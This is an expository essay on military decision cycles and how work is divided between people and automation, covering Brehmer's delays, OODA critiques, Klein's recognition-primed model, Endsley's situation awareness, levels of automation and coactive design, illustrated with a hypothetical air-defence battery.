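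Brehmer distinguishes four delays, and a heating system has all of them. When a room cools, a few minutes pass before the sensor registers the change, which is the information delay. The thermostat then switches on the boiler almost at once, so its decision time is tiny. The room gets no warmer until the hot water reaches the radiators, and this wait between starting an action and its first effect is the dead time. The room then warms gradually, and the time constant measures how long the effect takes to develop. (Engineers define it more strictly, as the time in which a gradual change completes about 63 per cent of its course. In the examples below it means the time from the first effect to the intended one.) Because the decision time is already so short compared with the other delays, a thermostat with a faster chip would not warm the room noticeably sooner.

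Brehmer's military example is the Six-Day War of 1967. The Israeli air force had an advantage because its ground crews could refuel and rearm aircraft much faster than their opponents could. Suppose a mission lasts one hour and flying goes on for 12 hours a day. An aircraft that spends two hours on the ground between missions can fly four missions a day, while one that spends 15 minutes can fly nine. The number of missions more than doubles without anyone making a decision faster. A general on the slower side who decided in half the time would still have to wait for the aircraft.

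The same reasoning applies to automation. In one invented case, a commander on the ground learns of an enemy movement after 10 minutes and takes 2 minutes to decide. The units then take 20 minutes to get into position and another 15 to block the road. The second case adds invented times to the earlier air-defence example. The radar and software take 2 seconds to produce a warning, the operator has 20 seconds to approve, the launcher takes 1 second to fire, and the missile flies for 5 seconds.

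| Delay | Ground operation | Air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Information delay | 10 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Decision time | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Dead time | 20 minutes | 1 second |
| Time constant | 15 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Total | 47 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Decision time as a share of the total | 4% | 71% |

The case for removing people to gain speed depends on which delay is longest. If software halves the commander's decision time, the operation takes 46 minutes instead of 47, and removing the commander would only cut it to 45. Halving the dead time, perhaps by keeping the units closer to the road, would save 10 minutes without changing the commander's role. In the air-defence case, human approval takes up most of the cycle, and removing it would cut the total from 28 seconds to 8.

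It also depends on whether the time saved is needed. An aircraft detected 60 kilometres away and flying at 250 metres a second will take four minutes to arrive. A 28-second cycle fits into that eight times, so removing the operator would save 20 seconds that the battery doesn't need. The crew of a ship with a Phalanx gun do need the time, because no operator could approve each shot at a sea-skimming missile before the missile hit.

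"Decision time" can also include other kinds of delay. The 10 seconds the operator spends waiting for a neighbouring unit's answer are an information delay within her part of the cycle. A direct data link that brought the answer in 2 seconds would save 8 seconds and leave her better informed. Removing her from the cycle would save more time, but her 20 seconds are the only part of it in which anyone can discover that the aircraft is an airliner.

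### When speed becomes the aim

Enthusiasts for military AI often assume that the human is the slow part. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes the retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain, who in 2017 described a kind of conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop and responses become almost instantaneous. Responses could be that fast in a cyberattack, where the action itself takes milliseconds, but not in the ground operation above, where the trucks would still need 20 minutes. White is more careful and calls the decision step the bottleneck only at extreme speeds.

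Boyd's admirers mostly deny that he wanted speed for its own sake. Greenwood and Hoffman credit him with stressing relative tempo, meaning one side's pace compared with the other's. Polk, who had served in Bosnia, found that dictating the pace of events mattered there even when moving quickly did not. Richards adds that taking longer can help, citing research on car makers which found that delaying decisions could shorten the design of a whole car, because a company that chooses later has less need to revise its choices. Boyd also took from Sun Tzu a pattern in which one side does what its opponent expects until the moment is right and then strikes suddenly, so that it is fast only at the end.

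Daniels (2021) argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that military planners who judge AI mainly by how much it accelerates the loop may get faster but worse decisions. A force that races through its own cycle may also lose touch with what its opponent is doing and act before the most favourable moment. Talk of "outpacing" the enemy's loop encourages planners to imagine an enemy who thinks as they do, with similar information and aims. When many people and machines are working at different speeds, an error in what one of them observes can spread to more places, and there is less time to notice it.

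Daniels also worries about escalation. He cites a 2020 RAND Corporation wargame in which machine speed made a crisis escalate faster, and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals that the other side wanted to calm things down. One wargame can't establish how real governments would behave, but it shows how a gain in speed could hurt both sides. Some of his technical doubts, such as those about image recognition, reflect the technology of 2021. His argument about speed holds up better because he means it to apply even to AI that works perfectly.

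He suggests that armed forces look first at jobs such as maintenance and logistics, where they have plenty of representative data and a mistake is less likely to kill someone. Brehmer's analysis gives another reason to start there. Software that predicts which part of an aircraft will fail next can shorten the aircraft's time on the ground, which in 1967 mattered more than how fast a general made decisions. Lyle argues more broadly that much of the US defence community came to treat paralysing the enemy as the goal of war, when a lasting peace requires two societies to adapt to each other over years. A force that cares only about outpacing its opponent may speed "headlong toward strategic irrelevance".

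*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), a US National Defense University paper, is about contests over what people believe and how they decide. Beliefs keep changing while a headquarters works through its cycle, so a decision may no longer suit the situation by the time anyone carries it out. If a headquarters takes three days to approve a rebuttal of a rumour, for example, people may have moved on, and the rebuttal may only remind them of the rumour. Going slowly in order to keep checking also risks missing the chance to act. Murray and colleagues therefore want commanders to aim not only for tempo but also for "temporal synchronization", which means keeping their understanding in step with the changing situation.

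Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, propose that machines should observe, orient and act at their own speed within limits that people set. People would supervise the whole cycle and take direct control at the point of decision. Letting a machine decide would improve synchronisation but sacrifice accountability for the use of force, a trade-off they consider unacceptable. They sketch the proposal without data and don't explain how a commander would measure synchronisation or know that it had been lost.

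Brehmer's delays help make this concrete. The commander in the ground operation decides at minute 12, on information that was already 10 minutes old when it arrived, and nothing happens on the road until minute 32. That long delay makes a faster decision almost worthless, but it leaves time to reconsider the order. A drone that refreshes the picture every few seconds is little use unless someone keeps watching during those 20 minutes and has the authority to call the units back. The air-defence operator has one second between approval and launch, so unless she can destroy the missile in flight, any checking has to come before she presses the button.

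## Which other models describe how people decide?

The operator with 20 seconds to approve a launch has time for perhaps one enquiry. The OODA loop does little to help the operator choose it, because Boyd's diagram contains no goals and doesn't describe how anyone carries out its four activities. Psychologists have offered fuller accounts. Bryant and Brehmer each designed a loop to replace Boyd's, Gary Klein built a model from interviews with firefighters, and Mica Endsley developed a theory of awareness that researchers have applied mainly to pilots. These psychologists disagree about what deciding consists of, and a designer would get a different idea from each of them about what to put on the operator's screen.

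### A plan, and what would prove it wrong

In *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, Bryant (2003) describes a decision process that starts with a plan. The commander holds two mental models, which represent the parts of a situation and how they relate. The "conceptual model" is the plan as the commander expects it to unfold, a series of states leading to the goal. The "situation model" is the commander's understanding of the current situation.

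In the critique phase, the commander asks which assumptions would make the plan fail if they were false, and what information would reveal this. In the explore phase, people and sensors search for that information, while a filter monitors everything else and passes on only what meets preset criteria. The commander then compares the updated situation model with the plan. The commander can adapt by ignoring a discrepancy that hardly matters, finding another way to the same goal, or changing the goal itself. Action is not a separate phase, because the army carries out the plan continuously while the commander works through the loop.

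Bryant calls the active search a "directed telescope", a term he takes from the historian Martin van Creveld. During the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant explained to trusted aides how he expected a battle to go, so that when they rode off to look, they would know which news mattered to him.

Suppose the operator's battery protects an airfield near a corridor used by airliners. Under the morning's plan, airliners cross at 9.10 and 9.40, and the crew treats anything else heading for the airfield as a threat. At 10.05 the software flags an aircraft as hostile. The plan's most dangerous assumption is that airliners run on time, so the useful question is whether one is late. The operator probably couldn't think of that question in twenty seconds, but would have time to ask it if the crew had worked it out before the shift and already had a line open to the civil controllers.

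Bryant argues that evidence that could overturn a plan is worth more than evidence that supports it, partly because people tend to look for support. That is roughly right, but a calculation with invented numbers shows what makes a check useful. Say the odds are 4 to 1 that the aircraft is hostile. Its speed fits an attacker and an airliner equally well, so reading the speed leaves the odds where they were. Now suppose that 80 per cent of airliners would answer a radio call in time, and that 2 per cent of attackers would fake an answer. If a reply comes, the odds become 4 × 0.02 to 1 × 0.80, or 1 to 10. If none comes, they become 4 × 0.98 to 1 × 0.20, or nearly 20 to 1. Silence supports the label and is still informative. The call is worth making because an airliner and an attacker would probably respond differently. (Even at 20 to 1, about one such aircraft in 20 is an airliner.)

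The filter is the risky part of the model. Bryant accepts that a commander who uses the plan to decide what to look for may miss something important that nobody expected. For example, a message about a medical flight from an unlisted airstrip would seem irrelevant to a commander whose plan includes only two airliners. Bryant offers CECA as a framework for weighing the risk of surprise against the risk of overload, but reports no test of it. He also presents it as a description of how people naturally think, which is hard to reconcile with his point that people look for supporting evidence. Someone with that habit would skip the critique, so the critique phase is better read as advice.

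A machine designed around CECA would show the operator the assumptions behind its "hostile" label, the evidence against that label, and the information its filter has discarded.

### Functions instead of stages

Brehmer's replacement, the Dynamic OODA or DOODA loop, describes command as three functions it must accomplish, with no fixed sequence of steps. Information collection supplies data, sensemaking turns the data into an understanding of what to do about the mission, and planning turns that understanding into orders. The orders lead to activity, whose effects come back as new data after the delays Brehmer distinguished. Each function depends on the others' output, but they can overlap. One person, a large staff or a computer could perform any of them.

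People's goals come from their mission. Jensen and Brehmer (2005), in *Sensemaking in the Fog of War*, stress that a military staff studies a situation because it has a task to accomplish, and that it would notice different things if it had a different task. If the operator's only mission is to protect the airfield, she treats an unidentified aircraft as a target until something clears it. If she must also keep the corridor safe, she has to consider that the aircraft might be an airliner.

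In the 20-second case, the radar collects the information. The software does most of the sensemaking when it labels the aircraft "hostile", and it does the planning when it proposes a missile. The operator seems to perform one of the OODA loop's four steps, the decision, but she performs none of the three functions in Brehmer's scheme. She only controls whether the planned launch goes ahead. To give her a share of the sensemaking, the machine would have to show the data behind its label next to the mission and the rules for opening fire. It would also have to let her enter another interpretation and see how the proposal changed.

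Jensen and Brehmer studied sensemaking in 99 Swedish army captains, who worked in 16 teams of five to seven. In the scenario, a division from a fictitious country had landed in Stockholm and a port to the south, and each team had six hours to write part of a brigade order for the counter-attack. Eight teams received the location of every enemy unit, while the rest received the incomplete picture a staff would normally have. Two military experts graded the plans, with moderate agreement (a correlation of 0.64). Jensen then analysed videos of eight teams, four with good plans and four with poor ones, without knowing which were which. She scored seven aspects of their work from 1 to 6, including how thoroughly they examined the situation and how well the commander involved everyone.

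Teams with good plans averaged 35 points out of 42, compared with 21 for teams with poor plans. Complete information about the enemy made no detectable difference to the teams' plans or how they worked. Jensen and Brehmer suggest that the fog of war may lie partly in the minds of the people deciding.

The study was a pilot and provides only weak evidence. One person did all the scoring, and picking teams from the top and bottom exaggerates the link between good discussion and good plans. Able officers may simply be better at both. With so few teams, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from better information. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a fuller display will produce better decisions by itself. One team also shows how hard it is to judge sensemaking from outside. Its commander controlled every step and used his staff to support his own thinking, and the team spent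 40 minutes playing its plan through. Jensen inferred that its members understood the plan well and gave the team 29 points, but the experts had rated the plan among the worst.

### Recognising what to do

ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) recounts an interview in which a fire chief began by telling Klein, "I don't make decisions," and insisted that he just followed protocol.

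Klein came to think that such people were describing their experience accurately. In his recognition-primed decision model, an expert recognizes a situation as a familiar type, and so knows which cues to watch, what should happen next, what goal is sensible and what response is usual. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out that response. They go ahead if it works, adjust it if there is a problem, and turn to another response if they can't fix it. They consider options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. The model's most important claim, according to Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience can make the first option a person considers a plausible one.

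In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of these (81 per cent), the commander matched the situation to a familiar one and acted on the match. At 18 (under 12 per cent), the commander consciously compared options, and at the remaining 11, the commander had to devise a response to something unfamiliar.

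Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station. It burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. The crews compared options at 8 of 22 decision points there (36 per cent), against 10 of 134 (7 per cent) in the other incidents. Lack of experience may explain the difference. Group consultation may also explain it, since the crews made almost all of these comparisons that way, and people who must agree have to tell each other what the alternatives are.

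In another case, a firefighter led his men into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back, and sprayed it. The water had less effect than it should have. He noticed that the house was very hot and very quiet, and ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. Within a minute of their leaving, the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect didn't match an ordinary house fire. Recognition can therefore warn experts that a situation doesn't fit the familiar pattern, but only if they can perceive the cues. A commander outside, looking at a screen that showed "fire at rear, being treated", would not have had those cues.

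The interviews relied on the commanders' memories, in a few cases of events more than five years old. Much of the coding relied on the researchers' inferences, and they did not formally check whether two coders would agree. They did guard against confirmation bias by asking first about deliberate comparison of options and looking for other explanations only when they found no such comparison. The larger limitation is that they studied how commanders decided without assessing whether the decisions were right, and they did come across some errors of judgement.

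The same pattern appears in naval air defence, which is much closer to the operator's job. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites an analysis of warship officers in which 87 per cent of the information exchanges used to assess a situation involved matching features to past experience. Another 12 per cent involved building a story to explain what the officers saw. When choosing an action, the officers recognised a tactic that suited the rules of engagement 94 per cent of the time.

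An experienced operator who watches an aircraft climb steadily along the corridor may recognise it as a departing airliner. She then expects it to keep climbing and to answer on a civil frequency, and she will notice if it turns towards the airfield instead. An approval prompt can change what she recognises. If she has seen 500 prompts in exercises and 499 were correct, the most familiar pattern at work is the prompt itself, and her usual response is to approve it.

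Klein's model implies that the machine should show its operator how an aircraft has behaved over time, in a form she can recognise, and not just a verdict. Morrison and colleagues built displays on this principle for the US Navy, in a programme set up after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One panel replayed a contact's height and distance from the ship. Another listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, what was unknown, and what an officer would have to assume to accept the assessment. For instance, an officer may have to assume that an aircraft is armed to treat it as a threat, and a friendly aircraft could fly over to check. Bryant starts from a different theory but would want much the same panel.

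Eight expert teams tried an earlier version of the system in a simulator, each running two scenarios with their usual equipment alone and two with the new displays added. With the displays, they talked significantly less to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. These results are encouraging, but none of them measures how often teams avoided shooting down an airliner, and the researchers could not separate the effects of individual panels. The officers disliked one panel, whose coloured squares showed how closely a contact fitted a template for known threats, and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it. Perhaps the officers wanted to compare contacts with known threats themselves rather than have the panel do it for them.

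### Knowing what is going on

Endsley's theory describes what a person needs to know before deciding. She divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. An operator reaches the first level when she knows that an aircraft is at 3,000 metres and descending, the second when she understands that it is following the approach path for a civil airport, and the third when she foresees that it will turn away from the battery in about half a minute. Her goals direct her attention throughout.

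The levels help to classify errors. In tests of the Navy's existing equipment, Morrison and colleagues found that officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. These are failures to retain basic facts, and better displays can help. The new system put an arrow beside each altitude to show whether it was rising or falling. Other officers kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, regardless of later information. They might have seen every new reading and still misunderstood it, so a clearer altitude display would not have been enough.

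A machine designed around Endsley's theory would show trends and likely futures, such as where the aircraft will be when the 20 seconds run out and where it would be if it were on approach. *OODA Loop 2.0* (Kennedy, 2021) is a US Marine Corps officer's thesis that combines Boyd's loop with the work of Endsley, Klein and others. It warns that sensors and networks can introduce errors of their own, so a commander can no longer assume that observations are accurate.

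The usual objection to situation awareness is that people treat it as a cause when it only names a result. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), the psychologist John Flach pointed out how easily this becomes circular: a pilot's mistake is blamed on lost situation awareness, and the only evidence of the loss is the mistake. Endsley partially answers this by distinguishing the state of awareness from the process of reaching it, and by measuring the state separately from performance. She freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks people what was happening. Someone can score badly on this test and still perform well, so the concept isn't just another name for poor performance. The method works in a simulator, where the experimenter knows what was happening, but an accident investigator often has little to go on except the outcome, and then "loss of awareness" doesn't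 help explain it.

Jensen and Brehmer object more broadly that a commander in the field can rarely compare their picture with the true situation, and learns only whether actions had the expected results. That objection is weaker in the air-defence case, because the aircraft either is or isn't an airliner, and a radio call may reveal which in time.

### When to trust a hunch

If experts mostly act on recognition, the value of a human check depends partly on how good that recognition is. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman examined when intuition can be trusted. Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition and Klein for studying its successes, but they largely agreed. Intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and if the person has had a good chance to learn those cues through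 practice with prompt, clear feedback. The outcome need not be certain, since poker involves a lot of luck but is regular enough for players to become skilled. A person's confidence in a hunch is poor evidence that it is accurate, because people can feel just as sure in fields where nobody can predict much.

Firefighters mostly meet both conditions. Burning houses behave in fairly regular ways, and a commander who sprays the wrong place finds out within a minute.

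A reviewer of machine recommendations is usually worse off. An officer who tracked aircraft by hand for years may have sound intuitions about aircraft, at least until they fade from lack of practice. Knowing when the software is wrong is a different skill, and there may be no cues to learn it from. A mistaken "hostile" label can appear in the same colour and typeface as a correct one, after the same sort of track. A software update may also change the kinds of mistakes the software makes, so what the officer learned last year no longer applies.

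Feedback is often even scarcer. If a reviewer handles 40 recommendations a day and one in 200 is wrong, she encounters an error about once a week, and learns from it only if somebody tells her. What she learns also depends on her decision. A loan officer who overrides a machine and refuses an applicant will never know whether that person would have repaid, and if she approves the loan, a default may take years. The air-defence operator may never face a real launch decision. If she does and holds fire, the aircraft may leave without anyone learning what it was.

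Some reviewers, such as programmers who run a machine's code a few minutes after checking it, get quick feedback, though only on faults that the tests can expose. Exercises with known answers can give operators similar practice if the errors in them resemble those the software makes. Organisations could also tell reviewers how past recommendations turned out, including some that the reviewers rejected. Without such feedback or practice, a reviewer's feeling that a recommendation looks right deserves little trust, and she needs evidence that she can check.

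The models also place human agency in different parts of the work, and they have had very unequal amounts of testing.

| Model | What starts a decision | Where goals sit | What human agency consists of | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CECA | A mismatch between plan and situation | In the plan | Questioning the plan and changing its means or ends | No direct test reported; draws on general research into thinking |
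| DOODA | A mission, then news of effects | In the mission, which guides sensemaking | Working out what the data mean for the mission | One small pilot study of sensemaking, not of the whole loop |
| Recognition-primed decision | A familiar pattern, or a break in one | In the recognised situation, which suggests what to aim for | Recognising, imagining an action through, and adjusting or rejecting it | Interviews with fire commanders and naval studies support it as a description; accuracy depends on cues and feedback |
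| Situation awareness | Outside the model, which covers what comes before deciding | In the person, directing attention | Understanding and foreseeing well enough to judge; power to act is a separate matter | Measurable in simulators; weak as an explanation of accidents |

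## How can the work be divided between person and machine?

Klein, Brehmer and Bryant disagree about what a decision consists of, but in each of their models somebody works out what a situation means and what to do about it. Boyd called the first of these tasks orientation, and anyone dividing a job between people and machines has to decide who does it. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that orientation has to stay with people, and that automating the smaller decisions around it makes human judgement matter more.

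### Can a machine orient itself?

Machine learning models, according to Johnson, find patterns in past data and use them to fill in what is missing, so they do best where data are plentiful and the future resembles the past, as in satellite navigation or logistics. War is different, he argues, because an opponent reacts, breaks the rules and invents new ones. Data are also scarcest for the gravest cases, such as brinkmanship between nuclear powers. A model of that would have to learn from simulations, and whoever built them would have to guess how the adversary behaves.

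Johnson thinks people cope better with novelty than machines because they can look for the best explanation of an odd event and reflect on their own thinking. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved an automated warning of a missile attack. The system had mistaken light reflecting off clouds for a missile. Petrov's case shows that a person can do this, but it doesn't show how often people do. Johnson claims only that experience, culture and luck give humans "a sporting chance".

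Johnson then argues that armed forces can't contain the problem by giving machines only small tactical jobs, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. One battery's mistaken shot could widen a war. Junior officers would therefore need the political judgement of a senior commander and would have to decide in real time whether to believe the software. Johnson calls such officers "strategic corporals", a term he takes from the US general Charles Krulak, and doubts that training alone can produce them. He adds that better sensors would tempt senior commanders to become "tactical generals" who run the battle from afar, which would deprive junior officers of practice in the judgement they would need.

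The premise about machines fits current AI poorly. Johnson limited his argument to "narrow" AI, such as facial recognition and digital assistants, and granted that a more general AI could complete the whole loop without people. The leading systems of late 2026 are not narrow in his sense. A single model can write software, interpret images and draft plans, and AI agents look up new information and revise their approach as they work. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that experts had sought for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can only extend patterns in old data.

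Mathematics is an easier test for machines than a crisis, however, because a computer can check every step of a proof. In a crisis, the other side hides its intentions, and nobody may ever learn whether a different response would have worked better. So recent progress undermines Johnson's general claim that machines can't handle novelty, but it doesn't show that they can judge an adversary's intentions. People have the same difficulty. By the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set out, no general has had enough practice with nuclear crises to develop trustworthy intuitions about them, so the lack of data is a reason to distrust a person's confidence as well as a machine's.

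Johnson wants people to decide questions such as which national interests justify sacrificing soldiers' lives and when a state should sue for peace. Even if a machine gave a well-argued answer, citizens might still want the decision to rest with someone they can remove from office.

### Shaping a choice before anyone makes it

A popular way to divide the work is to let machines predict and people judge, but Johnson expects the line between the two to blur. One of his examples is a "digital triage assistant" that a NATO command was working on with Johns Hopkins University to help decide which casualties should get care first. Estimating someone's chance of surviving without surgery is a prediction, while deciding whether a wounded soldier comes before a badly wounded civilian is a judgement. If the screen shows a single ranked list, its designers have already combined the two, and a medic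 who follows it makes no judgement about the order.

Johnson gives several reasons to expect this. Tired people under pressure tend to defer to machines, for example, and governments that fear falling behind their rivals have little patience for careful boundaries. He also cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has "power" over people's "cognitive intake" if it chooses what to show them without disclosing what it left out. Annett and Giordano (2026) similarly argue in *Losing the Loop* that military software can rank, frame and narrow information before an operator sees any of it.

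This claim holds even if machines are good at orientation. Suppose planning software compares 40 responses to a border incursion and shows a commander the three with the lowest expected losses. All three use force, and a diplomatic protest ranks ninth. The commander chooses freely among the three but never considers the protest, even if the software calculated every loss correctly. A more capable machine would not solve this and could make it worse, because a better record gives the commander less reason to ask for the rest of the list.

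Human staffs also leave things out of briefings, but a commander can ask a staff officer what is missing, and different officers might omit different things. If every headquarters used the same software, it would tend to omit the same options in each. It would help the commander if the software displayed its ranking rule and the options it had rejected, and let her rank the options again by another measure, such as the risk of escalation.

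### Ten levels and four functions

Designers needed a way to describe such arrangements long before modern AI. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation while studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles. The table lists them in the form later writers generally use, with the air-defence battery as the example.

| Level | What the computer does | In the air-defence battery |
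|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew watches the radar and decides alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three responses |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends a launch, which the crew must carry out |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The missile launches if the operator presses "approve" |
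| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto it | The missile launches after 20 seconds unless she refuses |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The missile launches and a message tells her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The launch appears in a log that she can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports only launches that it classes as unusual |
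| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The missile launches with no report and no way to step in |

The person is in the loop up to level 5, on it at level 6 and out of it from level 7. The scale is more precise than those labels, but it measures different things at different points. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 concern who makes the final decision, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the person learns afterwards. The scale also omits the work done before the options are generated. Two batteries could both be at level 5 even if one crew had identified the aircraft themselves and the other had only a label from the software.

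Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offer a finer scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They grade automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital could automate diagnosis and leave treatment to a doctor, or have a doctor diagnose the patient and use software to choose the dose.

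The next table gives rough grades on the four functions for the approval and veto versions of the battery, and for a hypothetical third version in which the operator does more of the analysis.

| Function | Approval version | Veto version | Evidence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the radar finds and filters aircraft | High: no change | Medium: the operator can also ask civil controllers |
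| Analysing it | High: the software labels the aircraft "hostile" | High: no change | Medium: the software lists evidence for and against, and she decides what the aircraft is |
| Selecting a decision | Medium: the software proposes a launch and waits | High: the launch goes ahead unless she refuses | Low: she chooses the response |
| Carrying it out | High: the launcher fires on approval | High: the launcher fires when time runs out | High: the launcher fires on her order |

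Replacing approval with a veto changes only the decision and what triggers the launch, so the operator's knowledge of the aircraft stays the same. The evidence version changes what she can know, but gives her more work to do in the same 20 seconds. If she can't finish that work in time, her extra responsibility for the analysis does little good.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation for each function by asking first how it would affect the people involved, and then how reliable the automation was and how serious its mistakes would be. They warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In the battery, automating the label replaces the job of identifying aircraft with the job of judging labels.

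### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction that automating more of a task improves results while the automation works but worsens them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, since "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Results are probably worse after a failure because people who do less of a task know less about its current state when they have to take over.

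Their main evidence is their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and checked whether performance rose or fell with the ranking. On a scale from −1 (performance always fell as automation increased) to 1 (it always rose), the average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to work by hand. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Because the method ranks results by whether differences were statistically significant, it indicates the direction of an effect but not how much performance people lost.

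The decline after a breakdown looked steepest in experiments that moved from automated analysis to automated choice of action, where the correlation was −0.90. This is a weak basis for a general rule, because only two of the six such experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and overlapping teams ran both. If the pattern holds, a designer who worries about failures should be especially reluctant to automate the decision.

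With a trade-off like this, how much to automate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a battery gets 1,000 alerts in exercises and the software gets 10 of them wrong. With a display that gives only evidence, operators mishandle 20 of the 990 correct alerts and miss 3 of the 10 errors. With one that recommends an action, they mishandle 5 and miss 7. The recommendation cuts the total number of mistakes from 23 to 12. But it prevents 15 ordinary mistakes and adds 4 missed errors, so it is worth having only if a missed error does less than 3.75 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If an ordinary mistake means a slightly late launch and a missed error means a destroyed airliner, the evidence-only display is better, even though it leads to more mistakes.

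Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off exists in complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only 4 of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Those four gave little support for the trade-off. In one, military personnel planned routes for drones, and their routine performance was worse with more automation.

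*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant, with different amounts of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

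In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) present this experiment alongside three others. One, at a French simulator, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting performance during failures, awareness or workload. The slides describe that study's participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so it is weaker evidence about experts than it might appear. In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the crew helped when something went wrong. The researchers searched for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 candidates, but concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

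Wickens and colleagues object that the licensed-crew experiment tested the wrong failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software becomes unavailable or recommends the wrong step, but in the experiment a valve would not close and the procedure software kept working. Software that helps people manage faults may well help more when it does more, as long as the software itself works. Wickens and colleagues also object that the awareness test covered which measurements mattered but not their current values, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, which fits the lumberjack prediction.

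These objections are strong enough to leave the question open, as Wickens and colleagues conclude. But the meta-analysis still relies on students, who may have had only hours of training. For the air-defence operator, the worrying failure is a wrong label from software that otherwise seems to work. The nuclear experiment did not include such a failure, so its results offer her little reassurance. We also can't tell from the meta-analysis how large her disadvantage would be, particularly if she has years of experience.

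Levels of automation have also proved hard to use outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning describe airlines that wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit an ordered set of levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. In one of the control-room studies, experts had classified six scenarios by how automated they were. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the experts' classifications from logs of automatic and manual activity, they could get almost any result by changing the formula.

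### Working as a pair

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods reject assigning tasks by listing what people and machines are each good at. Their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems* treats a person and a machine that work together as a single system, and examines how that system stays in control when something unexpected happens. Sanderson, in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, describes the idea as fundamental to their school of research.

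In air defence, the joint system includes the crew, the software and the civil controllers. A designer who takes this view would ask how this system could detect that a scheduled airliner was late. The software may have no flight plans and the controllers may not know that the battery is about to fire, so giving either of them more tasks would not help. The crew, software and controllers need a way to exchange information before the deadline.

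The approach has spread to other fields where control passes between people and machines, though it still leaves engineers to decide what to build. Lundberg, of Linköping University in Sweden, proposes a framework for studying the "joints" where these handovers happen. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, contrasts viewing people and automation separately with viewing them jointly, and expects uncertainty and surprise to remain part of any complex system.

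In *Coactive Design*, the roboticist Matthew Johnson (not the James Johnson who wrote about orientation), Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer more practical advice. They argue that handing out tasks and then supervising them ignores coordination, since what one party should do often depends on what the other is doing. Systems that adjust their autonomy as they go have the same problem, because someone must still work out what to adjust and when, and each change affects the rest of the work.

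Their central term is interdependence, meaning the relationships that parties rely on to manage what they need from each other. A need is "hard" if the activity cannot happen unless it is met, and "soft" if meeting it is an opportunity to do the activity better. A blind person who starts relying on a guide dog to get around then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, an air-defense battery crew that relies on software to identify aircraft needs a way to challenge the software's label, which was unnecessary when the crew did the identifying.

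Coactive design therefore calls for each party to be observable, predictable and directable. If the software is observable, the operator can see which explanations it has considered. If it is predictable, she knows that it won't launch while she is waiting for an answer. If it is directable, she can tell it to keep tracking the aircraft for another 15 seconds. The requirements also apply to her. The software might detect that she has opened a line to the civil controllers, predict a delay, and direct her attention to a change of course in the meantime.

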